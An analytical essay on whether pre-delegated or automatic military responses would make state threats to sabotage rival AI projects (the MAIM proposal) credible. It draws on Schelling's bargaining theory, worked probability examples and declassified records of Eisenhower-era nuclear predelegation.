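# Pre-delegated and automatic responses as a way to make threats against AI projects credible

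## The problem of a threat that nobody believes

In pre-delegated and automatic responses, a state's leaders decide in advance what their forces will do if a stated event occurs, and give up some of their freedom to decide otherwise when it does. They may authorize commanders to fire without a further order, give a unit written instructions, or have a machine start the response itself. The best-known examples involve nuclear weapons. Leaders have wanted retaliation to go ahead even if they were dead, and enemies to take their threats seriously.

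Since 2025 the second of those aims has come up in discussions of artificial intelligence. Some strategists expect states to threaten to sabotage or strike a rival's most advanced AI projects. Others answer that the rival would not believe the threat, because carrying it out could start a war between nuclear powers.

### Threats, promises and tied hands

Suppose Anna holds the internet contract for a house of four, and her three housemates owe her their shares each month. If she warns them, before anyone has missed a payment, that she will cancel the contract if someone does, she is practising deterrence, which is using a threat to prevent an action that has not yet happened. If two of them have already stopped paying and she threatens to cancel unless they start again, that is compellence, which is using a threat to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. Compellence is generally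 harder. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, give the usual reason: a target that complies has visibly given in, and leaders want to avoid that embarrassment. Both kinds of threat also contain an assurance, the implied promise that no punishment follows if the other side complies. If the housemates expect Anna to cancel anyway, her threat gives them no reason to pay.

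Anna works from home, so cancelling the contract would hurt her as much as anyone. The housemates know this, so her threat has little credibility, which is how likely the threatened side thinks she is to carry it out. She could fix that with a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes it hard or impossible to go back on a threat or promise. For example, she could have the provider end the contract on the first of any month in which fewer than four payments have arrived. Her reluctance would then no longer matter, because the missing payment would be the trigger, the observable event that sets off the response.

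She has also taken on the risk of a false alarm, a signal that the trigger condition has occurred when it has not. If a bank error holds up one transfer, the house loses its connection even though everybody paid. She may still be able to ring the provider and stop the cancellation. Strategists call this recall, the ability of leaders to halt a response they have already authorised or set in motion. Recall would save her from the bank's mistake, but housemates who know about it can hope she will relent.

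### The threat against AI projects

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang named the AI version of this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It is the situation in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls MAIM probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger of war on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every intellectual task.

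A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop new weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear arsenals no longer protected them. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. They therefore have a motive to disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this may decide not to try. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of this argument, identifies an "intelligence recursion" as the most plausible route to dominance. In such a recursion, AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could catch up.

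Any major power could make this threat against another. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presented the proposal to a general audience, opens with a case in which Beijing is close to superintelligence and Washington threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. It predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would do the same if the United States got there first. Later commentators mostly treat the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

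The saboteur's actions would depend on how far the conflict has escalated. The mildest are espionage and covert interference with training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Open cyberattacks are more severe, followed by physical strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in December 2025, gives a more detailed and more violent list. It includes hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the continental United States. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

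A threat to sabotage a rival's recursion is deterrence if it is meant to keep the rival from starting. Once the project is running, the same threat is compellence, which is harder because the rival has to visibly shut down something valuable.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being annihilated in return. Hendrycks and Khoja insist that the resemblance is loose, because MAD relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on preemption, with the saboteur acting when it sees a dangerous project instead of waiting for an attack. They use this difference to set aside objections about whether a state could strike back after a first strike or identify its attacker. But the difference also makes MAIM's threat less credible, since a leader who orders a missile strike on a data centre starts the fighting with every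 city intact, while one who orders nuclear retaliation has already lost cities.

### Why a rival might not believe it

*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divides credibility into capability and will. The threatened side has to believe that the other side can carry out the threat and that it would. Much of the criticism concerns capability. Mazarr says the basic threat "just isn't credible" because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. *Refining MAIM* adds that developers who notice a corrupted training run can resume from the last sound version, so sabotage would more likely delay a project than end it.

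No commitment device helps with any of that, because an attack that would fail still fails if it is ordered in advance. Delegation and automation can only address doubts about whether the threatener is willing to attack, so the case for them depends on how much of the disbelief comes from those doubts.

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project may not be believed because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the victim can deter the sabotage itself. The United States declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so even less violent sabotage, such as a cyberattack, carries some risk of nuclear war. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American superintelligence instead. Conventional strikes could also be mistaken for nuclear ones because, according to Delaney, China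 seemingly has no way to launch its long-range missiles at the United States so that Washington would know they carried no nuclear warheads.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that advanced AI will end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If Fearon is right, a threat to sabotage an AI project is less credible, because the saboteur would still face nuclear retaliation and a state still protected by its own arsenal has less reason to take that risk. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, replies in effect that leaders' beliefs matter more than the technical facts, and that a state could attack because of a mistaken fear. Leaders may also fail to believe a threat that is real. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that MAIM works only if the key people already believe in it, and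 that there is always someone who hasn't heard.

Delaney put rough numbers on the whole chain, with China as the threatener:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70%.
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months: about 60%.
- If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: about 60%.

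Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance of the outcome that MAIM's proponents predict, a slowdown of six months or more. Doubts about China's resolve affect the second and third steps. China may fear escalation, and Washington may take the threat for a bluff, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

These figures are one analyst's judgements. If a commitment device made the Chinese action certain and changed nothing else, the product would rise from 0.25 to 0.7 × 1 × 0.6, or 0.42. Even that is probably too high, because the 60% in the second step also reflects doubts about whether sabotage would work. If Washington believed the threat beforehand, it might be more willing to back down, which would raise the third figure. It might instead make a binding commitment of its own. Delaney lists a credible American commitment to severe retaliation among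 the options for people who would rather see the United States race ahead. If both governments had bound themselves in this way, neither could easily back down.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state can make its threats believable without committing itself in advance. It can start with small acts of sabotage to show that the rival has crossed a line and that it is willing to go further. It can also leave the exact line vague. They give the example of the American power grid. Generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken the grid down, though rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone. The gradual approach seems sound for inexpensive, deniable measures, which intelligence services might undertake anyway. It does less to make threats of violence believable. However many small steps a government has taken, its leaders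 still have to choose whether to bomb a data centre, and the rival can still doubt that they will. A commitment device would add the most credibility to threats of this kind, but a mistake in carrying them out would also do the most harm.

### From leader control to automation

Leaders can give up that choice in three main ways. With pre-delegation, they authorize subordinates before a crisis to use force under stated conditions without a new order. The subordinates may act but do not have to, as if Anna let her brother cancel the contract if he thinks the others have stopped paying. A standing order tells a unit in advance what it must do when a stated event occurs. Under such an order, the brother must cancel on the first of the month if a payment is missing, but he still has to check the account, and he could disobey. An automatic response goes further, because a machine or fixed procedure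 sets it off once its conditions hold, with little or no new human decision, as in the arrangement with the provider.

| Arrangement | Who decides that the moment has come | When the leaders choose | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full leader control | The leaders | During the crisis | They can withhold the order, and sometimes cancel it |
| Pre-delegation | A commander, who may hold back | Beforehand, by granting authority | Possible while they can reach the commander |
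| Standing order | A unit, which has to recognise the event | Beforehand, by fixing event and response | Possible if a counter-order arrives in time |
| Full automation | Sensors and software | When they approve the design and switch it on | Only through a built-in override, and only if there is time |

The order of the rows is a simplification, because a system can rank differently from one column to another. A machine with a slow countdown and a working override may leave leaders more control than a submarine captain whom they cannot reach. Real systems also combine the types. The Soviet system Perimeter monitored for nuclear explosions and checked whether it could still contact the leadership, but it then passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns of a possible system nearer the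 automated end, a "cyber dead hand". This software would retaliate without human input after a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill a state's leaders or cut them off from their forces.

Schwartz and Horowitz expect a threat to become more credible as people have less discretion over carrying it out. An officer with launch authority still has to decide to launch, and may find that as irrational as the president would. A computer does not weigh the consequences unless its programmers make it do so. Yet Schwartz and Horowitz grant that people still make choices under full automation, because someone designs the system, someone activates it, and someone may be able to override it, and a rival can doubt those choices instead. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they note that a state would be unlikely to hand over its source code to prove that it had such a system,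 and that if automation brought an advantage, states would have a reason to bluff about having it.

### The question and the evidence

How much more believable does a threat against an AI project become when a state gives up discretion over carrying it out, and how much does this add to the risk of false alarms and unwanted escalation? The risk is easy to imagine. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship by force in spring 2026, after an analyst used a language model to produce an intelligence report that wrongly placed nuclear weapons components on board. In that case, people still had to decide whether to use force.

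There is no direct record of automatic threats against AI projects, so the evidence has to come from neighbouring cases. Mazarr finds that neither Washington nor Beijing yet seems to think about AI in the way MAIM predicts, and Schwartz and Horowitz note the lack of historical data even for automated nuclear coercion. Game theory can show when tying one's hands should persuade a rival, but not how strongly real leaders would react. Archives document what presidents and generals delegated, but often they did so in secret, and an arrangement cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. A few governments have declared their delegation openly, but outsiders cannot be sure that the orders behind it are real.

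Experiments measure belief directly, but they use an invented crisis. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested automated nuclear threats on British members of parliament and members of the public. Evidence about the dangers of automatic responses comes from records of false alarms and mistaken attacks involving systems built to detect missiles and aircraft. A trigger for MAIM would instead have to detect progress in a research programme, and analysts disagree about whether anyone could define how much progress should set it off.

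## What theory says about giving up control of a threat

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explains why a negotiator can gain by giving up options. He describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows it. Before making an offer, the buyer places an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who would rather have $16,000 than no sale has to accept that price. The buyer gains because he has made it too expensive for himself to offer more.

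Threats work similarly but are conditional. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a declaration that, if the other side misbehaves, one will do something one would then prefer not to do. If one would want to do it anyway, he calls the declaration a warning, which needs no commitment device. Schelling argues that a threat can be plausible even if it would hurt the threatener at least as much as the target, which other game theorists had denied. Once the target believes that the threatener has no choice, the target compares only its own outcomes.

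A threatener can arrange this in several ways. A driver can go too fast to stop in time. A motorist can hand a claim to an insurance company, which will go to court over a small sum because it has a reputation to protect. A politician can publicly stake his reputation on the threat. Automatic responses resemble the speeding car. Pre-delegation resembles the insurance company only if the commander is more willing to act than the president. In all these cases, the threatener leaves the other side with what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid the damage.

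### The Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took this reasoning to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a computer wired to enough hydrogen bombs to cover the planet in fallout. If it detected a nuclear attack on its owner, it would set off all the bombs. Nobody could intervene, so an attacker could not hope that the defender would lose its nerve.

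Kahn did not want the United States to build a doomsday machine. No deterrent is certain to work, and if this one failed, it would kill too many people and no one could limit the damage. He also worried that an attack by a third nuclear-armed country might set it off, destroying the owner and its main rival even if both had behaved sensibly.

The first objection is weaker for an automatic strike on a data centre, because the strike would not end life on Earth. War might follow, but leaders could still try to stop it. The worry about third parties applies more directly. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that hackers could use an automated nuclear system to start a war between their enemies. Similarly, someone who wanted the United States and China to fight could try to fake the signals that trigger a strike on an AI project.

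### Tying hands and sinking costs

In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two ways a state can make its word believable. It can tie its hands, which means arranging to suffer a loss only if it backs down, or it can sink costs, which means accepting a loss at the start that it can't recover whatever happens later. A government that spends billions on bombers within reach of a rival's data centres has sunk costs. The spending shows that it cares, but the money is gone whether or not it attacks. A president who promises on television to attack has tied his hands, because breaking the promise would lose him votes and damage his reputation. Political scientists call that penalty an audience cost.

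Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying hands when they can, even though it locks them in and makes war more likely (quoted in Dan Reiter's *Introduction* to his 2025 book *Untied Hands*). One attraction is that tying hands, by definition, involves no loss if the threat succeeds, whereas sunk costs are gone even when the rival gives way.

Audience costs may be too small to make threats against AI projects credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. The penalty for breaking such a promise has to exceed what an aggressive government would gain, and that gain might be enormous. Threats have the same problem, because a leader who would lose an election by backing down may still prefer that to nuclear war. Schelling shows that if a penalty is too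 small to change the threatener's choice, the threatener has merely arranged to hurt itself. Automation avoids the need for a large enough penalty by trying to remove the option of backing down.

### How much belief is enough

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to finish an AI project. Finishing is worth 10 to the rival if nobody interferes and −40 if the threatener strikes, while holding back is worth 0. If p is the chance of a strike, finishing is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p on average, or 10 − 50p. This is negative when p is above 0.2, so the rival should hold back if it thinks the chance of a strike is above 20%.

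This example applies Schelling's method to invented numbers. If X is the loss from punishment divided by the gain from going ahead unpunished, the threshold is 1/(1 + X). Here X is 4, so the threshold is one fifth.

Now suppose that leaders with full control would strike only 10% of the time. The rival knows this and goes ahead. The threatener then announces an automatic system that would strike 95% of the time, with the other 5% allowing for breakdowns. If q is the probability the rival assigns to the system existing and being switched on, it expects a strike with probability 0.95q + 0.10 × (1 − q), or 0.10 + 0.85q. That passes 0.2 when q is about 0.118, so the rival should hold back even if it sees only a 12% chance that the system is real and switched on.

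This is the best case for automation, and it depends on the stakes. If finishing the project were worth 100 instead of 10, the rival would stop only if it thought a strike was at least 71% likely, which would require it to be about 72% sure that the system was real. The threat is also weaker if the rival expects to lose something by stopping. Suppose the original project is still worth 10, but a rival that stops expects someone else to win the race, and values that outcome at −30. It would then stop only if it thought a strike was at least 80% likely, which would require it to be 82% sure that the system was real. The governments that MAIM most needs to deter are those that expect superintelligence to decide the future, and they would see both a large prize for winning and a large loss from coming second.

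### Mistakes and the rival's choice

There may also be a chance, f, that the threatener strikes a rival that has complied. Holding back is then worth −40f instead of 0, so the rival holds back only if 10 − 50p is less than −40f, which means p > 0.2 + 0.8f. If f is 10%, the threat works only if the rival expects more than a 28% chance of a strike for going ahead, up from 20%. If f were 100%, no threat could work, because the rival would have nothing to lose by finishing.

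Schelling also considered accidents, and compared the risk to that of a watchdog, which is more likely to bite passers-by the fiercer it is towards intruders. But he counted accidents only as a harm to the threatener and treated the rival's threshold as unchanged. When the rival expects the same accidents, they also weaken the threat.

How much mistakes weaken the threat depends on where they come from. If only the automatic system makes them, a rival that doubts the system is real also doubts that it will be hit by mistake. Suppose the system, if real, would hit a compliant rival 10% of the time. The rival would then have to be 13% sure that the system is real to be deterred, compared with 12% for a system that never errs. Even a system that made this mistake half the time could deter a rival that was 22% sure it was real.

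That result is less reassuring over a longer period, because a 2% chance of an accidental attack each year becomes an 18% chance over ten years. The calculation also assumes that the rival can only finish its project or hold back, but a rival that expects an accidental attack might instead try to disable the system or strike first.

### The threatener's own balance

A state considering such a system has to weigh the harm the system would avert against the strikes the state would regret. Suppose the rival's finished project would do the state 30 units of harm, while a strike would end the project but do the state 100 units of harm, including any war that follows. Its leaders would then rather accept the project than strike.

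Suppose also that, without an automatic system, the rival goes ahead 80% of the time and leaders strike in 10% of those cases. With the system, a strike follows 95% of the time if the rival goes ahead and 5% of the time if it complies. The table gives the threatener's average losses if the system cuts the chance of the rival going ahead to 20%, and if the chance falls only to 30%.

| Average cost to the threatener | No system | Rival goes ahead 20% of the time | Rival goes ahead 30% of the time |
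|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that finish | 21.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Strikes on a rival that went ahead | 8.0 | 19.0 | 28.5 |
| Mistaken strikes on a rival that complied | 0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Total | 29.6 | 23.3 | 32.5 |

The system is worth having in the middle column but does more harm than good in the last. In both, most of the harm comes from the system responding as designed to a rival that has ignored the threat, and much less comes from false alarms. A more accurate trigger would not reduce the harm from those intended responses.

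Schelling gives several reasons why even a rational rival might go ahead. The threatener may have misread the rival's preferences or failed to communicate the threat. The rival may already have committed itself to continuing, or it may have lost the ability to stop. He proposes threatening a chance of punishment instead of a certainty. In the example above, if the rival fully believed the machine would work as described, a 25% chance of a strike would be enough to deter it, and strikes on a rival that went ahead anyway would fall by about three quarters.

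The remedy is less useful against a rival that doubts the machine is real. For the threat to work, the rival would have to be 67% sure that a machine with a 25% chance of striking was real, but only 12% sure if the chance were 95%. The near certainty of a strike makes up for the rival's disbelief, but it also means the threatener will almost certainly suffer the consequences of a strike whenever the threat fails.

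### Threats against a project already under way

The calculation so far concerns deterrence. To stop a project that is already running, the threatener needs pressure that begins before the rival complies and ends when it does. Schelling compares this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to capsize it unless the other rows, the other won't believe him, but will have a reason to row if he starts rocking the boat.

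The ideal instrument, in his account, would be a small box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with a known small chance of provoking total war, and the owner cannot stop it until the other side meets the demand. Once the box is running, the owner does not have to decide on war. He adds that the more automatic the box is, the less reason the enemy has to wait and see whether the owner's nerve fails.

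The odds have to be low because compliance takes time. If a government needed ten weeks to shut down a project and prove it, a 1% weekly risk of disaster would add up to about 10%. With a 10% weekly risk, the total would be 65%, so the disaster would probably happen before the rival finished complying. An automatic threat of a single large strike unless a running project stops by a set deadline avoids this build-up, but it brings back the problem of what happens if the rival misses the deadline.

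### What the rival must know, believe and be able to do

None of this works unless the rival knows about the arrangement before it acts. Schelling observes that the house buyer's bet needlessly gives up flexibility if the seller doesn't learn of it and understand it. This mistake is central to the plot of the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, whose director Schelling advised, according to Reiter. The Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet told anyone about it when an American general orders an attack.

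The rival also needs to know what would set the system off. Intentions are hard to observe, so Schelling recommends tying threats to visible acts, even if this means punishing people for carrying weapons instead of using them. A threat against an AI project might have to be tied to very large chip purchases, which outsiders can see more easily than AI systems doing research. But a rival might buy the chips for something harmless, and a clear rule would then lead to mistaken strikes.

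Another drawback of publicity is that the evidence needed to prove a capability may help the other side defeat it, as Schelling notes. For example, a state that planned to sabotage a data centre through a hidden software flaw could hardly prove its capability without showing the rival what to repair.

The rival also has to believe the announcement. In the worked example, a state with no automatic system gets the full benefit if its rival thinks there is a 12% chance that it has one, and it runs no risk of an accidental strike. This makes bluffing attractive, and the rival can work that out, so it should discount what it hears. Suppose the rival thinks that 5% of governments in the threatener's position would really build such a system and announce it. The announcement raises its belief to 12% only if fewer than about 39% of the other governments would announce one falsely.

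Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim more convincing by testing the system, announcing it publicly so that its leaders would lose face by giving it up, or telling the rival about it in private. A test would show that the system works, but not that it remains switched on. They add that the claim is more believable when the stakes are high and the leader has a reputation for taking risks.

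A rival that believes in the system will look for a way around it. The seller in the house example could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. Similarly, a rival could hack an automatic system, blind its sensors or destroy it. The rival can also advance in small steps. Schelling points out that if the only punishment is a large one, the other side can avoid any single act dramatic enough to trigger it. AI developers could do this by adding chips and automating research a little at a time.

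The threatener could answer each small step with a small punishment. Schelling thinks this is more believable, because the first few punishments show that the rest will follow. This supports the gradual sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja favour.

Finally, the rival must be able to comply and must expect to be safe if it does. Schelling describes a game in which a player gets 1 for defying a threat and 0 for giving in, because the threatener would still want to punish a player that gave in. Giving in becomes worth 4 only if the threatener also promises to leave a compliant player alone.

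For AI projects, the promise not to attack a government that complies may be harder to make than the threat. A government that stopped its most advanced research would want to know that the saboteur's system could detect this and would then spare its other data centres. It would also want some assurance about the saboteur's own AI projects, because if the saboteur went on to build superintelligence, the government would have complied and still lost.

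### When both sides bind themselves

If one side can commit itself, the other usually can too. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter in a society where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The buyer signs a final offer of $16,000, and before it arrives, the seller signs one for $19,000. Both would have preferred a deal at any price in between to no deal, but neither can now accept one.

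Two governments could do the same with an AI project. One might automate a strike on any project that passed a certain point, while the other automated its retaliation for any strike. If each learned of the other's system in time, one of them might still turn its own off. Otherwise they would have set up a war that neither wanted, even though each government's decision made sense when considered separately.

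Moving early is also an advantage. Schelling observes that a threat can no longer deter a rival that has already committed itself to finishing, and only makes the mutual damage certain. An automatic threat could therefore speed up the race it was supposed to slow, because a government that expected one would have a reason to hurry its project past the point where it could stop, or to convince others that it had.

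If two countries' systems each automatically answer a strike by the other, an accident in either system can also start an exchange. If each system has a 5% chance per year of striking by accident, the chance of an accidental exchange is almost 10% per year. This assumes that the accidents are independent. They might not be, since one side's alert could look like preparation for an attack to the other side's sensors.

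Fear can have a similar effect where people are still in charge. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small initial chance of attack can grow because each side fears what the other fears. His best-known example is a householder who meets an armed burglar on the stairs at night. Both would prefer that the burglar simply left, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. These two people can hesitate or speak, whereas automatic systems would do so only if their designers had built in that ability, and a designer who wants the threat to be believed has a reason to leave it out.

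### Why leaders keep their hands free

Schelling himself thought the possibility of a collision would discourage people from committing themselves. Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, goes much further and argues that states do not tie their hands to make their threats more effective. They prefer to stay able to avoid what he calls the wrong war, one they would not choose to fight when the time came. He thinks this is why they avoid binding alliance treaties and will not let computers start wars.

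Reiter thinks leaders avoid tying their hands partly because some ways of doing so would work, and would then drag them into a war. He allows for exceptions, and finds that President Lyndon Johnson did believe in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam. When leaders do bind themselves, they do it as loosely as they can. More often they sink costs, which adds credibility while leaving them free to back down.

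His evidence comes mostly from the years since 1945. He finds that every alliance treaty from that period is worded flexibly enough for a member to stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. In two data sets of coercion attempts involving nuclear-armed states, he finds no clear case in which a state got its way by creating a risk of accidental war, with the partial exception of the Cuban Missile Crisis. In *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, Reiter (2025) concludes that no state, including the Soviet Union with its Perimeter system, has given a computer the power to carry out a commitment to go to war independently of people.

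Schelling read some of the same history differently. He thought that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky. He also warned that surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. A long run of peaceful crises is better evidence of safety than a single one, but it is not conclusive. If twenty crises each carried a 5% risk of war, all twenty would end peacefully about 36% of the time.

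Reiter's argument seems strongest on what leaders prefer. It is hard to find governments that have knowingly given up the power to avoid a major war, and a binding threat to bomb another nuclear power's data centres would require them to do so. His argument applies less to sabotage that is unlikely to lead to war, because leaders have less reason to fear committing themselves to it.

If he is right, rivals should also be more sceptical of any state that says it has automated its response. In the bluffing example, if the rival thinks only 2% of governments would build such a system, the announcement is convincing enough only if fewer than about 15% of the others would lie. The same preference for a way out would weaken a real system. If leaders kept an override and would use it half the time when a rival went ahead, the chance of a strike would fall from 95% to 47.5%, and the rival would have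 to be 27% sure the system was real. The override would also let them stop some mistaken strikes, so it might still be worth having.

We can't tell from theory which of these numbers is right. The 12% result depends on a guess that leaders would strike 10% of the time, and on treating a government as one person who compares averages. Schelling considered it mainly an empirical question who can commit themselves, how, and whether the other side will understand that they have. Fearon and Reiter both accept that tying one's hands makes a threat more credible but raises the risk of war. They disagree about whether leaders think the added credibility is worth the risk, and the best evidence on that is what presidents and generals did when they could delegate control of nuclear weapons.

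## Archives on nuclear authority given to commanders

After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Harry Truman barred any further atomic bombing without his express approval, and in 1948 he refused to hand nuclear weapons over to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, secretly gave commanders some authority to use them. Much of the public evidence comes from the National Security Archive, a research centre at George Washington University that presses the US government to declassify its papers.

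### What Eisenhower allowed

Eisenhower started with air defence, where there might be only minutes to act. In late 1956 he let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions for the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and missiles. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) gives this chronology.

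William Burr published the instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001), though parts remain secret. They describe several kinds of major attack, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a large assault on American forces abroad. They mostly do not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces abroad, so if Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany using only tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

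The rules had barely changed by September 1964, when McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, summarised them in a memo that the National Security Archive later obtained. The table combines his summary with the conditions in the earlier papers.

| Situation | What a commander could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers approach the United States, or a submarine is about to fire missiles at it | Use nuclear weapons without consulting the president | Only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
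| Soviet forces attack American forces overseas | Use nuclear weapons against the attackers if the president is out of reach or catastrophic defeat is close | No strikes on Soviet territory unless the United States is also under attack |
| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States and nobody can reach the president | The head of SAC orders an attack on Soviet territory | He must know that a nuclear attack on the United States has really happened |

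Eisenhower thought shooting down bombers far from cities was much less serious than the other cases. In those cases, a commander had to make every effort to consult the president or a successor, unless he would lose his forces by waiting. The commander's authority lapsed as soon as he could reach one of them.

Eisenhower went over the drafts himself, tightening phrases that might let someone assume authority by accident. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. Later that year he insisted that senior commanders should not pass the authority down without his approval, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe. He also had the deputy defence secretary meet the commanders to make sure they understood the instructions the same way. These safeguards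 all relied on the judgement of a few senior officers. Burr writes that Eisenhower had great confidence in these officers.

### What his successors feared

In January 1961 Bundy warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a commander facing a large Russian military action might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the White House. Kennedy left the instructions in force anyway, and they still applied during the Berlin and Cuban crises.

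In January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide how to respond. The National Security Archive suggests that the Cuban missile crisis may have shaped his view, because the Air Force test-fired a long-range missile during the crisis. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the nuclear authority given to commanders, which Johnson understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

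This version was code-named Furtherance. It allowed commanders to attack the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc if a surprise attack made the president and his successors unreachable and officers confirmed nuclear explosions on American soil. According to the National Security Archive (2018), the term covered every country allied with Moscow or Beijing except Yugoslavia, so China would be a target even if it had done nothing. It is unclear how closely commanders would have followed the main American nuclear war plan. According to a 1961 estimate, carrying out that plan in full would have killed or injured 71% of people in Soviet cities and 53% in Chinese ones.

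By 1964 the war plan let a living president hold back strikes on China or on particular Soviet allies, including Romania. In autumn 1963, Romania's foreign minister had told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that Moscow had not consulted his country over Cuba and had placed no nuclear weapons in Romania. Rusk assured him that American planning would take this into account. A few months later, Furtherance still included Romania as a target. A diplomat's promise to spare a country does little to protect it unless someone changes the orders that commanders will follow once the diplomat is dead. The same could happen with an automatic threat against AI projects, because a government that had complied would remain a target until someone updated the system.

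Johnson's advisers did not propose correcting Furtherance until 14 October 1968. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) records their recommendations to let commanders strike one communist power without the other, allow a limited response to a small or accidental attack, and answer conventional attacks with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, by then the national security adviser, said of the old instructions, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

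Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, concludes that under the old orders even a conventional attack could have led to a full nuclear strike on both countries. The notes are less clear, because they mention a nuclear response to conventional attack without giving its size. In the Archive's later account, the all-out strike required confirmed nuclear explosions. On either reading, the orders were more rigid than the leaders of 1968 wanted. The notes also describe the full response as "ordered", which would make this part of Furtherance closer to a standing order than a permission.

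Nearly six years passed between McNamara's warning and the correction, perhaps partly because of secrecy. Burr notes that even people writing top-secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear command could not freely discuss the instructions, which left few experts able to find the faults.

### Retaliation or deterrence

According to their opening, the instructions to SAC were meant to let commanders defend the country and its forces when there was no time for a presidential decision. In principle, this authority could also deter a decapitation strike, because an attacker has less to gain from killing the president if commanders can retaliate without him. It can only have that effect if the attacker knows that commanders have the authority.

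American officials tried to keep the delegation secret. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of American nuclear weapons or expel American forces. In the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, talked publicly about delegation, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

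It is uncertain how much Moscow knew. Soviet officials could have read Goldwater's claims and disbelieved Johnson, learned more from spies, or assumed that any nuclear power would make such arrangements. Burr cites no Soviet document that settles the question, and he says the earliest published reference to the instructions may have appeared in 1983.

The instructions therefore seem to have been meant to allow a quick response and to keep retaliation possible after an attack on Washington. Burr adds that Eisenhower could tolerate the risks because he judged that Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves. On that view, the American arsenal was what deterred an attack, and the instructions were for use if deterrence failed.

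The American case is a limited guide to threats against AI projects. Eisenhower was addressing the problem that a dead president cannot give orders, whereas a government that threatens to strike a data centre would normally still have its leaders.

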